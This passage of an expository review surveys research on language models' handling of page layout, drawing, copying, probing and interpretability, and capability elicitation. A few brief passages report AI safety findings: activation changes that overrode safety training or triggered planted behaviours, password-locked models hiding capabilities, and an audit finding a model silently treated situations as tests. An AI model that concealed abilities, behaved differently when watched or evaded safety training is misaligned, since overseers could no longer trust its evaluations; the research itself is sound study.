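The control removes line breaks and horizontal spacing together, so it can't show how much each helped. A model that used only the line breaks could assign the first item in a row to the left-hand list and the second to the right-hand list, and would have trouble only with rows that held a single item. A third version of each page, with the line breaks kept and the spaces collapsed, would have separated the effect of the line breaks from that of the spacing.

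### Replacing the spaces with other characters

In a second control, Li and colleagues kept the positions the same but replaced the spaces in the gaps with tabs, carons (the small accent in "č") or the letter "a". Someone who worked out positions only by counting characters could use any of these.

Spaces have an advantage, however, because a model can receive a run of them as a single token that stands for a gap of a particular width. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have such tokens for runs of up to 81 spaces, and Llama2 has them for runs of up to 15.

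GPT-4-Turbo scored 98.82 when tabs replaced spaces, 93.90 with carons and 85.37 with the letter "a", all well above its 65.42 without layout. Its skill therefore did not depend on the special tokens for spaces. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 87.36 with tabs and 72.86 with carons, but its 45.79 with the letter "a" was below its score without layout. Llama2-13B scored lower with every substitute than it did without layout.

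The failures are harder to interpret than GPT-4-Turbo's success. When the filler is a letter, a string such as "aaaalenses" hides where the word begins. A model could represent the layout correctly and still fail to pick out the words, so finding them is an auxiliary factor in this version of the test.

Layout helped less with real documents. When Li and colleagues converted scanned documents to text and placed each piece at its original position, GPT-4-Turbo's score on questions about them rose from 65.00 to 69.63. On Chinese forms it rose from 82.54 to 85.51. The gains were probably smaller because the wording of a real form often makes clear which answer goes with which label, whereas nothing about jet skis suggests list A. They are still useful, and *GutenOCR* (2026) describes a document reader that can represent a page's layout using only spaces and line breaks.

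### The evidence that the skill comes from code

Li and colleagues argue that code is the main source. They first point to the tokens for long runs of spaces, which suggest that such runs are common in training data. They also searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, and found many laid-out passages from the programming sites GitHub and StackExchange.

The skill seems to begin in pretraining. Five of the models were available as base models, which had not yet been trained for conversation. All five predicted the test's text better with its layout than without it, even after the researchers padded the shorter version with line breaks to make the lengths equal. The difference grew after conversational training.

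To find out which data mattered, the team used catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose old skills when it trains on something new. They fine-tuned the five models on 100,000 ordinary examples without long runs of spaces, hoping to make them forget how to read layout. They tuned other copies on the same examples plus 100,000 examples of code, tables aligned with spaces, or puzzles about finding sentences in a grid of words. The table gives F-scores on the shopping lists before tuning and after tuning on ordinary data alone, then how many points each kind of extra data added to or subtracted from the second score.

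| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary data | Adding code | Adding tables | Adding puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 49.52 | 45.36 | +18.00 | −16.38 | +14.16 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.80 | 64.37 | +1.73 | −2.60 | +2.22 |
| Llama2-13B | 61.93 | 72.31 | +1.38 | −5.60 | −6.05 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 60.82 | 59.93 | +0.84 | −6.14 | +3.85 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 68.69 | 66.14 | +5.92 | −0.21 | +3.01 |

Adding code raised ChatGLM3-6B's score from 45.36 to 63.36, Baichuan2-13B's by about 6 points, and the other three models' by less than 2. Forgetting was also slight. Baichuan2-7B lost less than a point, and both Llama2 models improved, Llama2-13B by more than 10 points. Li and colleagues explain that the original Llama2 models tended to give long answers and sometimes ignored the required format, which tuning on ordinary examples apparently corrected.

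That explanation weakens the rest of the experiment, because it means a score could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to layout. The team could have checked this by also testing the tuned models on pages without layout, but the paper gives no such comparison. If tuning on code had improved ChatGLM3-6B's ability to read layout, its score should have risen mainly on pages with layout, whereas if it had only learned to answer in tidy lists, both scores should have risen.

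If runs of spaces taught the skill, the tables should have helped, because they are full of aligned columns. But all five models did worse with them than with ordinary data alone. The answer format may explain this result too. Every table question was about the contents of one cell, which could have taught the models to reply with a single item when the shopping-list questions required several. The puzzles, which required lists as answers, helped four of the five models.

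The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning on a mixture containing code can improve scores on this test, in one case by a lot. It does not show that the models first acquired the skill from code. Testing that would require training models from the start with and without the suspected source, as Briakou and colleagues did for translation. Li and colleagues say they could not afford this. Code remains a plausible main source, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the skill exists.

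### Composing a picture and writing it as code

Some models that learned only from text can also produce layouts. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could draw a recognizable unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. But if a model draws a bad unicorn, that single drawing doesn't show whether the model lacks information about where the legs go or has the information but can't express it in TikZ.

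*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) separates these possibilities with a benchmark called AM-Bench. Models draw on a 24-by-24 grid using six commands, including ones for circles and lines. The researchers invented this small drawing language so that models couldn't reproduce drawings from their training data.

In the translation task, the prompt gives the position, size and colour of every shape, and the model only has to write the code. The prompt never says what the picture shows. It might describe a red circle centred at row 12, column 12, but it would not call it a sun, because the word could prompt a familiar drawing. For each intended shape Rᵢ, the score compares the area it shares with the drawn shape Gᵢ to the area that the two cover together, and then averages over the n shapes:

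score = (1/n) · Σ |Rᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / |Rᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|

A perfect drawing scores 1, and shapes placed at random scored 0.072 on average. In the layout task, the prompt only names something, such as a sitting cat or a traffic light, and the model has to arrange the parts itself. Two models that can process images rate the results from 0 to 5.

The researchers tested eight models trained only on text and code. The table gives the layout scores from the stricter judge. The last column shows how much scores rose when the models drew in SVG, a common web graphics format, instead of the invented language.

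| Model | Translation (0–1) | Layout (0–5) | Gain from SVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 0.993 | 3.57 | +0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.994 | 3.44 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.995 | 3.30 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.992 | 2.92 | +0.26 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.991 | 2.87 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.980 | 2.41 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.929 | 2.03 | +0.51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.984 | 1.75 | +0.76 |

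CodeLlama could draw almost anything the prompt described exactly, but it was the worst at deciding what to draw. In 12 to 27% of its attempts, depending on the type of prompt, it produced little more than a single colour. The three models specialized for code came second, third and last, so extra training on code does not by itself make a model good at composition.

The ratings are rough. The other judge gave scores about a point higher, although it ranked the eight models in the same order. Two people compared 350 pairs of drawings and agreed on 71% of them. When they agreed on which drawing was better and the stricter judge also had a preference, it chose the same drawing 82% of the time. The ratings are good enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but not to reliably separate models a tenth of a point apart.

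In a smaller trial of the translation task, two models drew 13 everyday objects from exact descriptions. They got a perfect score on the eight that used only filled shapes, but averaged 0.731 on the five that included outlines, such as the handles of scissors. The drawing language could produce outlines, but the instructions described only filled shapes. The lower score would have looked like a weakness in geometry to someone who didn't know this.

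For the SVG comparison, Nedungadi and colleagues redrew every SVG image on the same coarse grid so that smoother lines wouldn't raise the ratings. Ratings still rose by 0.37 points on average, and they rose most for the models that had composed worst. Apparently these models couldn't show their full ability in the unfamiliar language, even though they could follow exact instructions in it. Another explanation is that models have read many SVG drawings and can repeat parts of them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and both may be true.

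### Looking for a plan before the drawing starts

Nedungadi and colleagues also tested whether a model represents a picture's layout internally before it writes any code. They used a probe, a simple predictor trained to read one kind of information from a model's activations. The probe used the activations produced by a prompt to predict a coarse six-by-six map of where the model would place shapes across repeated attempts at the picture.

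For all eight models, the probe predicted this map better than a similar predictor given only the words of the prompt. For two of the larger models, GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the researchers then split the map into the average layout that the other seven models drew for the same prompt and a remainder particular to the model itself. They scored the probe with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. The probe reached 0.55 and 0.57 on the shared part and almost exactly 0 on the remainder. Noise does not explain the low score, because the remainder was consistent enough across attempts for a probe to have scored around 0.9. Before drawing, these models seem to represent the layout that models generally draw for a prompt, but not the details particular to their own picture.

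A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. In a further experiment, the researchers cut off a drawing after its first command and added the model's own next command, either unchanged or with different coordinates. They looked at cases in which that second command had completed the picture. GLM-4 32B continued drawing 44% of the time when the shape was in its original place and 85% of the time when it was moved to an area the model would have left empty. Gemma 2 27B continued 2.5% and 41% of the time, respectively. Only the digits differed, so the models must have been sensitive to the shape's position.

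Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models build a picture step by step rather than carry out a fixed plan. The moved shapes are ambiguous evidence for this because, as the researchers point out, a model with a plan would also have a reason to keep drawing if a shape turned up in the wrong place. Where the models drew next might have settled the question, but Gemma tended to fill the gap left by the moved shape and GLM-4 did not. The probe's failure on the remainder is stronger evidence against a detailed plan, though a simple probe could miss a plan that the model stores in a more complicated form.

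### Pictures made of characters

For *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 5,135 pieces of ASCII art, or pictures made of typed characters, in 752 categories. They asked models to choose the right category for each picture from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

GPT-4o recognized 76% of the pictures when it received them as text and 77% when it received them as images. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognized only 40% from text, although the same line of models had scored 87.77 on the shopping lists. Locating words on a page is evidently much easier than recognizing a bird drawn with slashes and brackets.

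The newer GPT-5-mini recognized fewer of the pictures from text than GPT-4o-mini did (61% against 74%), although it did slightly better from images. The test limited answers to 50 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning and may have lowered GPT-5-mini's score. Contamination could have raised some models' scores, because the pictures come from a public website and may have been in their training data.

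Luo and colleagues also had models draw ASCII pictures, and scored the drawings with CLIP, a program that measures how similar two images are. CLIP could barely tell one category from another. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the drawings in one place and to CLIP in another, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the models draw.

When the characters themselves mean something, a model may read them and miss the picture they form. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) asked five models whether the tone of images was positive, negative or neutral. Each image showed a large negative word built from smaller characters, a technique people also use to get insults past automatic filters. GPT-4o was right every time when the large word consisted of solid blocks or simple symbols, 4% of the time when it consisted of random letters, and never when it consisted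 of positive words. The question partly explains the errors with positive words, since an image full of the word "GOOD" arguably does have a positive tone. But it doesn't explain the errors with random letters, which have no tone.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) found that characters can also help models read a grid. Levental made 15 grids of 15 by 15 cells and showed three models two versions of each as images. In one version, full stops marked the empty cells and hash signs marked the filled ones. In the other, the filled cells were black squares. The models had to write out the grid, and he calculated an F-score for the filled cells.

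| Model | Characters | Black squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

The scores for squares are even worse than they look, because a model that marked every cell as filled would have scored about 42, with about 27% of the cells actually filled. Both versions were images with the same pattern, and the models wrote the same kind of answer for each, so the difference in scores must come from how the models process characters and plain shapes.

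In a follow-up with three of the grids, Levental printed a 1 or a 0 inside each square. Claude's score rose to 79.6 and Gemini's to 85.7. The labels helped ChatGPT less, and its score reached only 51.1. Levental concludes that they made ChatGPT worse, but the paper's approximate scores for it on those three grids are 44, 30 and 30 with plain squares and 60, 52 and 48 with labels. The study is small, with a single trial per condition through public web interfaces, and a second run with Gemini gave noticeably worse results. Still, a gap of 34 to 54 points in three different models is unlikely to be due to chance.

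### Failing to copy a line

Some of the most capable models available in mid-2026 made mistakes when copying text, which seems simpler than any of these tasks. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to repeat strings exactly. Some strings used only two distinct symbols and were up to about 4,000 symbols long. Others were lists of 200 to 500 measurements that the model had to rewrite as a Python list. All fitted easily within the models' input limits. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%.

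Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counts a copy as wrong if it contains a single error. If a model copies each symbol correctly with probability a, independently of the others, it copies n symbols perfectly with probability aⁿ. For a = 0.999 and n = 1,000, this probability is about 37%.

Length is only part of the explanation, because the strings were also deliberately repetitive. In a separate test with three of the models, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a short block of m symbols, then switched each symbol with probability p, so a block survived unchanged with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The more blocks survived, the more repetitive the string was, and the less often the models copied it correctly.

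Wen and colleagues describe two ways a model can copy. It can copy by position, looking up the 500th symbol of the original to write the 500th symbol of the copy. It can also copy by context, searching the original for the last few symbols it wrote and writing whatever follows them there. Copying by context works well in ordinary prose, where a sequence of several words rarely occurs twice. In a string like 0101010001010, however, the sequence 010 occurs in many places, and different symbols follow it.

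Copying by position is awkward for a standard transformer because of how it represents distance. If the original has n symbols and b more separate it from the copy, each symbol is n + b places before its copy, and this distance changes with every new string. The method most current models use makes it easy to look back a fixed distance, but not one that depends on the length of the input.

The team proved that a one-layer transformer with this kind of position information can't copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. Two layers are enough in principle, so the design doesn't prevent large models from copying. The small networks that the researchers trained and examined used a mixture of both ways of copying. GPT-5.5's errors fit the pattern, but nobody has shown that it works the same way.

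Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row number and a column number. The column increases by one with each token, and a line break starts a new row at column zero. If the original is on one line and the copy on another, each symbol and its copy are the same number of columns apart, however long the string is. The researchers trained two versions of a model with 1.4 billion weights, one standard and one with 2D-RoPE, then fine-tuned both to copy strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. On strings about twice as long, the standard version copied 27% correctly and the 2D-RoPE version 100%. The two versions scored similarly on common-sense questions.

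The failures in the large models may partly reflect the test conditions. The prompts asked for only the copy, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in two models and set it low in a third. A model that could run a program would have little need to copy the string itself. But fine-tuning on copying did not fix the problem in Qwen3-8B, an existing model with eight billion weights, so at least in that case the wording of the prompt was not the whole cause.

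### Why spatial ability is not one thing

Finding an item on a shopping list and copying a string both require a model to track position, but copying requires more precision. Every item on a list is a different word, so a model can find "lenses" by its content. It then needs only a rough idea of how far along the line the word is to match it with the right label. When the lists are far apart, the model can be wrong by two or three characters and still choose the right label. In a repetitive string, only the exact position distinguishes one symbol from the next, and one slip makes the whole answer wrong.

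This explains how a model could read a layout almost perfectly and still miscopy a line. No published study seems to have given both tests to the same model. GPT-5.5 can probably read pages that GPT-4-Turbo had mastered two years earlier, but this is an inference.

Even if 2D-RoPE fixes one weakness, it might not fix the other, because its columns count tokens, while the columns on a shopping-list page depend on characters. If a gap of 30 spaces is a single token, 2D-RoPE counts it as one column, so a word beneath the label B may get a very different column number from the label. The model would still have to work out the width of each gap.

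The strongest reason to treat these skills as separate is that models can rank differently on different tests. If all the scores depended on a single spatial ability, a model that did better on one test should usually do better on the others. In Levental's study, Gemini scored lowest on grids made of characters but highest on the five emptiest grids of black squares, where it averaged 68, compared with 44 for ChatGPT and 30 for Claude. With one trial each, this is only suggestive and worth repeating with more grids.

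A better comparison would give several current models the same pages and change only the task. On each page, a model could name the items in one corner, copy the page exactly, and say which word is directly below another. The tester could then present the page as an image, and again with black squares in place of the words. Until someone does this, a tester who finds that a model can sort shopping lists should claim only that, since the result does not show whether the model can copy a table without errors or read a floor plan.

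## Evidence from inside the model

A model's answers often don't show how it produced them. A model that sorts shopping lists correctly might count characters, follow the line breaks or do something nobody has thought of. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine its internal calculations, which can reveal the strategy behind a correct answer and help predict where the model will fail. The calculations can also reveal information the model has that doesn't appear in its answers, which may point to a latent capability.

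A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with the text. Researchers read information from activations with probes, as in the AM-Bench drawing experiments. They also make causal interventions, changing some activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes.

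### Stopping a probe from learning the answer itself

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation in a list h by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher trains the probe on labelled examples, such as words marked as nouns or not. If the probe then labels other words correctly, the model may compute which words are nouns. But the activations may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned which words are nouns from the labelled examples.

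*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this risk. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to sort words into 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have represented these made-up categories, so a probe could learn them only by memorizing each word's category. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the grammatical task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

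| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe did almost as well on a nonsense task as on the grammar task, so its score of 97.3 is little evidence about ELMo. A smaller probe was almost as accurate on the grammar task, and its result was more informative.

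*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out a weakness in this control. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorization is the best strategy. A probe that is bad at memorizing could still have learned some other part of the real task by itself. Researchers therefore often add a second control by training the same probe on a network with random weights.

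### Information that is present but unused

Even a well-controlled probe can't show whether a model uses the information it holds. To find out, researchers have to change that information.

In an early demonstration, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello, written only as lists of moves. The network was never shown a board or the rules, yet its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer classified each square as empty, black or white from the network's internal activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random weights.

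The researchers then altered the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. If the network used this internal board, its predicted moves should now suit the altered position. They did, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The intervention also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, so the network wasn't just recalling games.

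Linear probes on Othello-GPT had error rates above 20%, and the team concluded that the model's representation of the board was not linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that linear probes work well if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A probe can therefore miss information if the researcher labels it differently from how the model represents it.

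### How a model decides where to break a line

Many documents in training data have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict line breaks too. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this.

In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one ends with "also called", 42 characters in. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new one. Let c be the number of characters so far, w the line's width and n the length of the next word with the space before it. The model should break the line when

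c + n > w

None of these numbers appears in the input. The model receives tokens of varying length without character counts and has to infer the width from earlier lines.

To find where the model represents these quantities, the team used features, which are patterns of activation that an algorithm finds without being told what to look for. The usual algorithm is a sparse autoencoder. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, then tries to rebuild x from z. Training minimizes

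‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Each number in z is one feature, and many features turn out to respond to a single recognizable thing. Gurnee and colleagues used a related method that produced 10 million features.

The calculation they found has four steps.

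1. The model counts the characters in the current line. Its attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens, each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break and an average length of about four characters. They then adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer already give a good estimate, and heads in the second layer refine it.
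2. It counts the characters between earlier line breaks in a similar way to get the line's width.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers. They respond strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width, whatever the width is. One such head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads tuned to different distances give a precise answer together.
4. Near the end of its calculation, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents these two lengths in almost independent directions, so a simple linear rule can separate words that fit from words that don't.

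When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 values distinct, and a separate dimension for each value would waste capacity. A curve also lets the heads in step 3 compare two quantities by rotating one quantity's curve until it lines up with the other's at a fixed offset.

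### Tests of the line-break account

The team first deleted the six-dimensional part of the activations that carries the count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but barely changed elsewhere. As a control, the team also deleted a random part of the same size.

A more precise test was to change the count without changing the text. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the true count and added those for another count c:

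a_new = a_old − μ_true + μ_c

This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the intervention was limited to those six dimensions. Altering the representation of remaining space also changed the prediction.

The third test altered the model's input text. The team noticed that some counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in files that record code changes, where restarting the count can make sense. They predicted that the marker would disrupt the model's line-break predictions in ordinary prose, and it did when they inserted it without changing the line's length. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most lowered the probability of a break only moderately. The few with a large effect mostly looked like code, and many of them also drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break. The researchers compare this effect to a visual illusion. The result is strong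 evidence for their account, because someone who had only watched the model break lines correctly would have had no reason to try "@@".

Some parts remain unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles a next word made of several tokens. The account also covers only one model, which is now old.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features for character count with place cells, brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular location. Ten features each respond to a range of positions in the line, and neighbouring ranges overlap. The ranges are wider later in the line, much as animals' sense of number is less precise for larger numbers. The features for remaining space resemble boundary cells, which respond at a certain distance from a wall. The researchers call the analogies imperfect. The resemblance is in how the model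 and the brain encode position, and overlapping ranges are an efficient way for almost any system to do that.

The study also adds to the evidence on page layout, because Claude 3.5 Haiku computes positions in characters even though it receives only tokens. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same attention heads help a model read columns.

### Answers a model holds but does not give

Line breaking is visible in a model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a case in which the output showed no ability to do the task. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, but half the conclusions did not follow, so it scored 50%.

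A linear probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. The researchers trained it on 29 types of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every type. Its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means a randomly chosen valid conclusion got a higher probe score than a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time.

But most of this information was also in the model's output scores. The model answered "yes" in every trial because its score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no". The gap between the scores was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. Raising the cut-off for a "yes" from a gap of zero to about 2.9, a value fitted on other types of argument, increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, and written reasoning raised accuracy to 90%.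 Ordinary elicitation could therefore have found this latent ability without a probe.

Some of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded rather than from logic. Without the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, because many false conclusions sounded less plausible than the true ones. When the false conclusion only swapped the roles of two things in the true one, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, which is better evidence that the model had used the premises.

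Villuri and colleagues removed the plausibility problem with a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. For routes of four to six moves, the probe's AUC was only 0.58, barely better than chance (0.5). For two or three moves it reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output scores, so the probe found a little information that the output scores missed.

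The gap can be larger for facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 facts, such as who someone's spouse is, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

A probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best method using only the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap, because K depends only on the order of the answers. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list. This result shows that the model's activations help to recognize the correct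 answer, which is easier than producing it.

Interventions can also make a hidden ability look larger than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering as amplifying abilities a model already has, rather than teaching it new ones. Whether that is true depends on where the steering direction comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let a model reason in writing, then inserted activations from that reasoning into a second run in which it had to answer immediately. They sorted these activations by whether they led to the correct answer, and used the sorted activations to build a separate direction for each question. With these directions, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved with written reasoning.

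The researchers needed the correct answer to build each direction, so some of the improvement may come from how they selected activations. On a yes-or-no question, for example, trying many activations and keeping those that produce "yes" will look like success whenever the correct answer is "yes". When they averaged the directions for a task and used the average for every question, accuracy stayed at 46%. The experiment shows that activations from written reasoning can carry useful information into a direct answer, but not that the model could have answered 85% of the questions directly.

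### An ability that appeared before prompts could reach it

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by following small image generators throughout training. The training images included large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The study tested whether the models could combine "small" and "blue".

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never learned to. The researchers also tried two other methods on saved copies of the models from different points in training. In the first, they added or subtracted the components for concepts such as "blue" in the model's internal representation of the prompt. In the second, which they call overprompting, they asked for a stronger blue than the training images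 contained. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

Neither method worked much earlier than that, so the interventions could not create the ability by themselves. The two methods also began to work at about the same time. When the researchers put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into copies saved earlier in training, these also began to succeed at about that point. The models had apparently learned to combine size and colour before they learned to do so in response to ordinary prompts.

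In a test with photographs of faces, the models never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts, even after two million training steps. Changing the models' internal representation produced such images from around 500,000 steps. The models were small and the combinations of concepts were simple, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that large models behave the same way. But their results show that a model can have an ability for a long time, or permanently, without showing it in response to the obvious prompt.

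### Searching features for unknown abilities

In all these studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Features could in principle remove the need to know this in advance, because an algorithm finds them without a list of concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the main strength of features. Simpler methods are often better at detecting a concept that the researcher can already name. In one comparison across 113 tasks, probes trained on features did no better than probes trained on the original activations.

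The line-break study supports this view. Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and interventions and made little progress, because they did not know they had to separate the line's width from the current count. They found the right quantities through the features. A simple linear probe predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985) but gave no indication that the model represented it as a curve.

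Even so, no published search of this kind seems to have found an ability in a language model that behavioural tests had missed and later confirmed. The existing searches have found other things:

- Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, compared the features of Llama 3.1 8B with ten common benchmarks. They found 314 concepts that none of the benchmarks covered, including legal ones. This shows where tests are missing, but a feature that responds to legal text does not show that the model can do legal work.
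- *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to the steps of written reasoning. It reports new behaviours that nobody had labelled in advance, and ways to strengthen or weaken habits such as backtracking. These are ways of reasoning rather than tasks that a model was thought unable to do.
- Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI researchers compared a model's features before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning. They already knew that its behaviour had changed and were looking for the cause.

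A 2024 project came closer to an open-ended search. It used an algorithm to choose changes to an early layer only for their large effect on later layers. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that some of these changes overrode safety training or triggered planted behaviours, and that others uncovered latent capabilities. Such a capability would count as a discovery here only if a serious attempt to find it by prompting also failed.

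Anthropic used internal evidence when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Its researchers report on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they trained a system to describe the model's activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output, and other methods supported the finding. Testers already knew that models could recognize tests, so the audit found hidden uses of a known ability.

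Inferring an ability from a feature takes a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could not clearly tell how the features differed by reading text that activated them. They understood the features only after testing them on text written with known line widths, which they could create because they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Someone searching for an unknown ability would have to guess from the features what task to set, and then test whether the model could do it.

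## Experiments that vary how abilities are drawn out

A tester who suspects that a model has some ability can keep the task fixed and change the conditions under which the model attempts it. If the score rises although the model has learned nothing new, the original conditions were hiding part of the ability. The main methods change different things:

| Method | What changes | What may have been in the way |
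|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording of the request | A misunderstood task |
| Worked examples | Solved cases in the prompt | An unclear task or answer format |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Written steps before the answer | Too little computation |
| Tools and scaffolds | The software around the model | No way to calculate, look things up or check results |
| Repeated attempts | The number of answers | Bad luck on a single try |
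| Larger token budgets | How long the model may work | An early cut-off |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | A habit that prompts can't override |

In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute described a checklist for experiments on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

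### Prompts and worked examples

Jiang and Zhai found, using questions about people in a line, that wording and written reasoning can matter a lot even for recent models. But this was one narrow task, so the result provides little evidence of how much either method would change scores on other tasks.

The effect of a worked example can vary widely within a single benchmark. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests whether a model can write instructions that give each AI agent in a team all the information its role requires and nothing else. A single worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 points in one set of ten tasks, by 30 points in another set, and by little or nothing when the team had five roles. Two other models included more irrelevant material in their instructions when given the same help in the first set.

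Examples can also raise a score without revealing any ability. In early trials of *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of whether models can analyse physics measurements, models sometimes repeated the answer to an example instead of working out their own. The benchmark therefore never pairs a question with an example that has the same answer.

A prompt can supply the ability it is supposed to reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't effectively provide the capability, brings it out. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable by this standard, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

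### Tools and scaffolds

A well-built scaffold can greatly improve the performance of a model that otherwise has little support. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

Starace's own experiment compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web and reading files. The simplest, ReAct, lets a model take an action, look at the result and choose the next action. The second has the model write a complete plan before it starts. The third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Five models attempted each of 139 questions three times with each scaffold.

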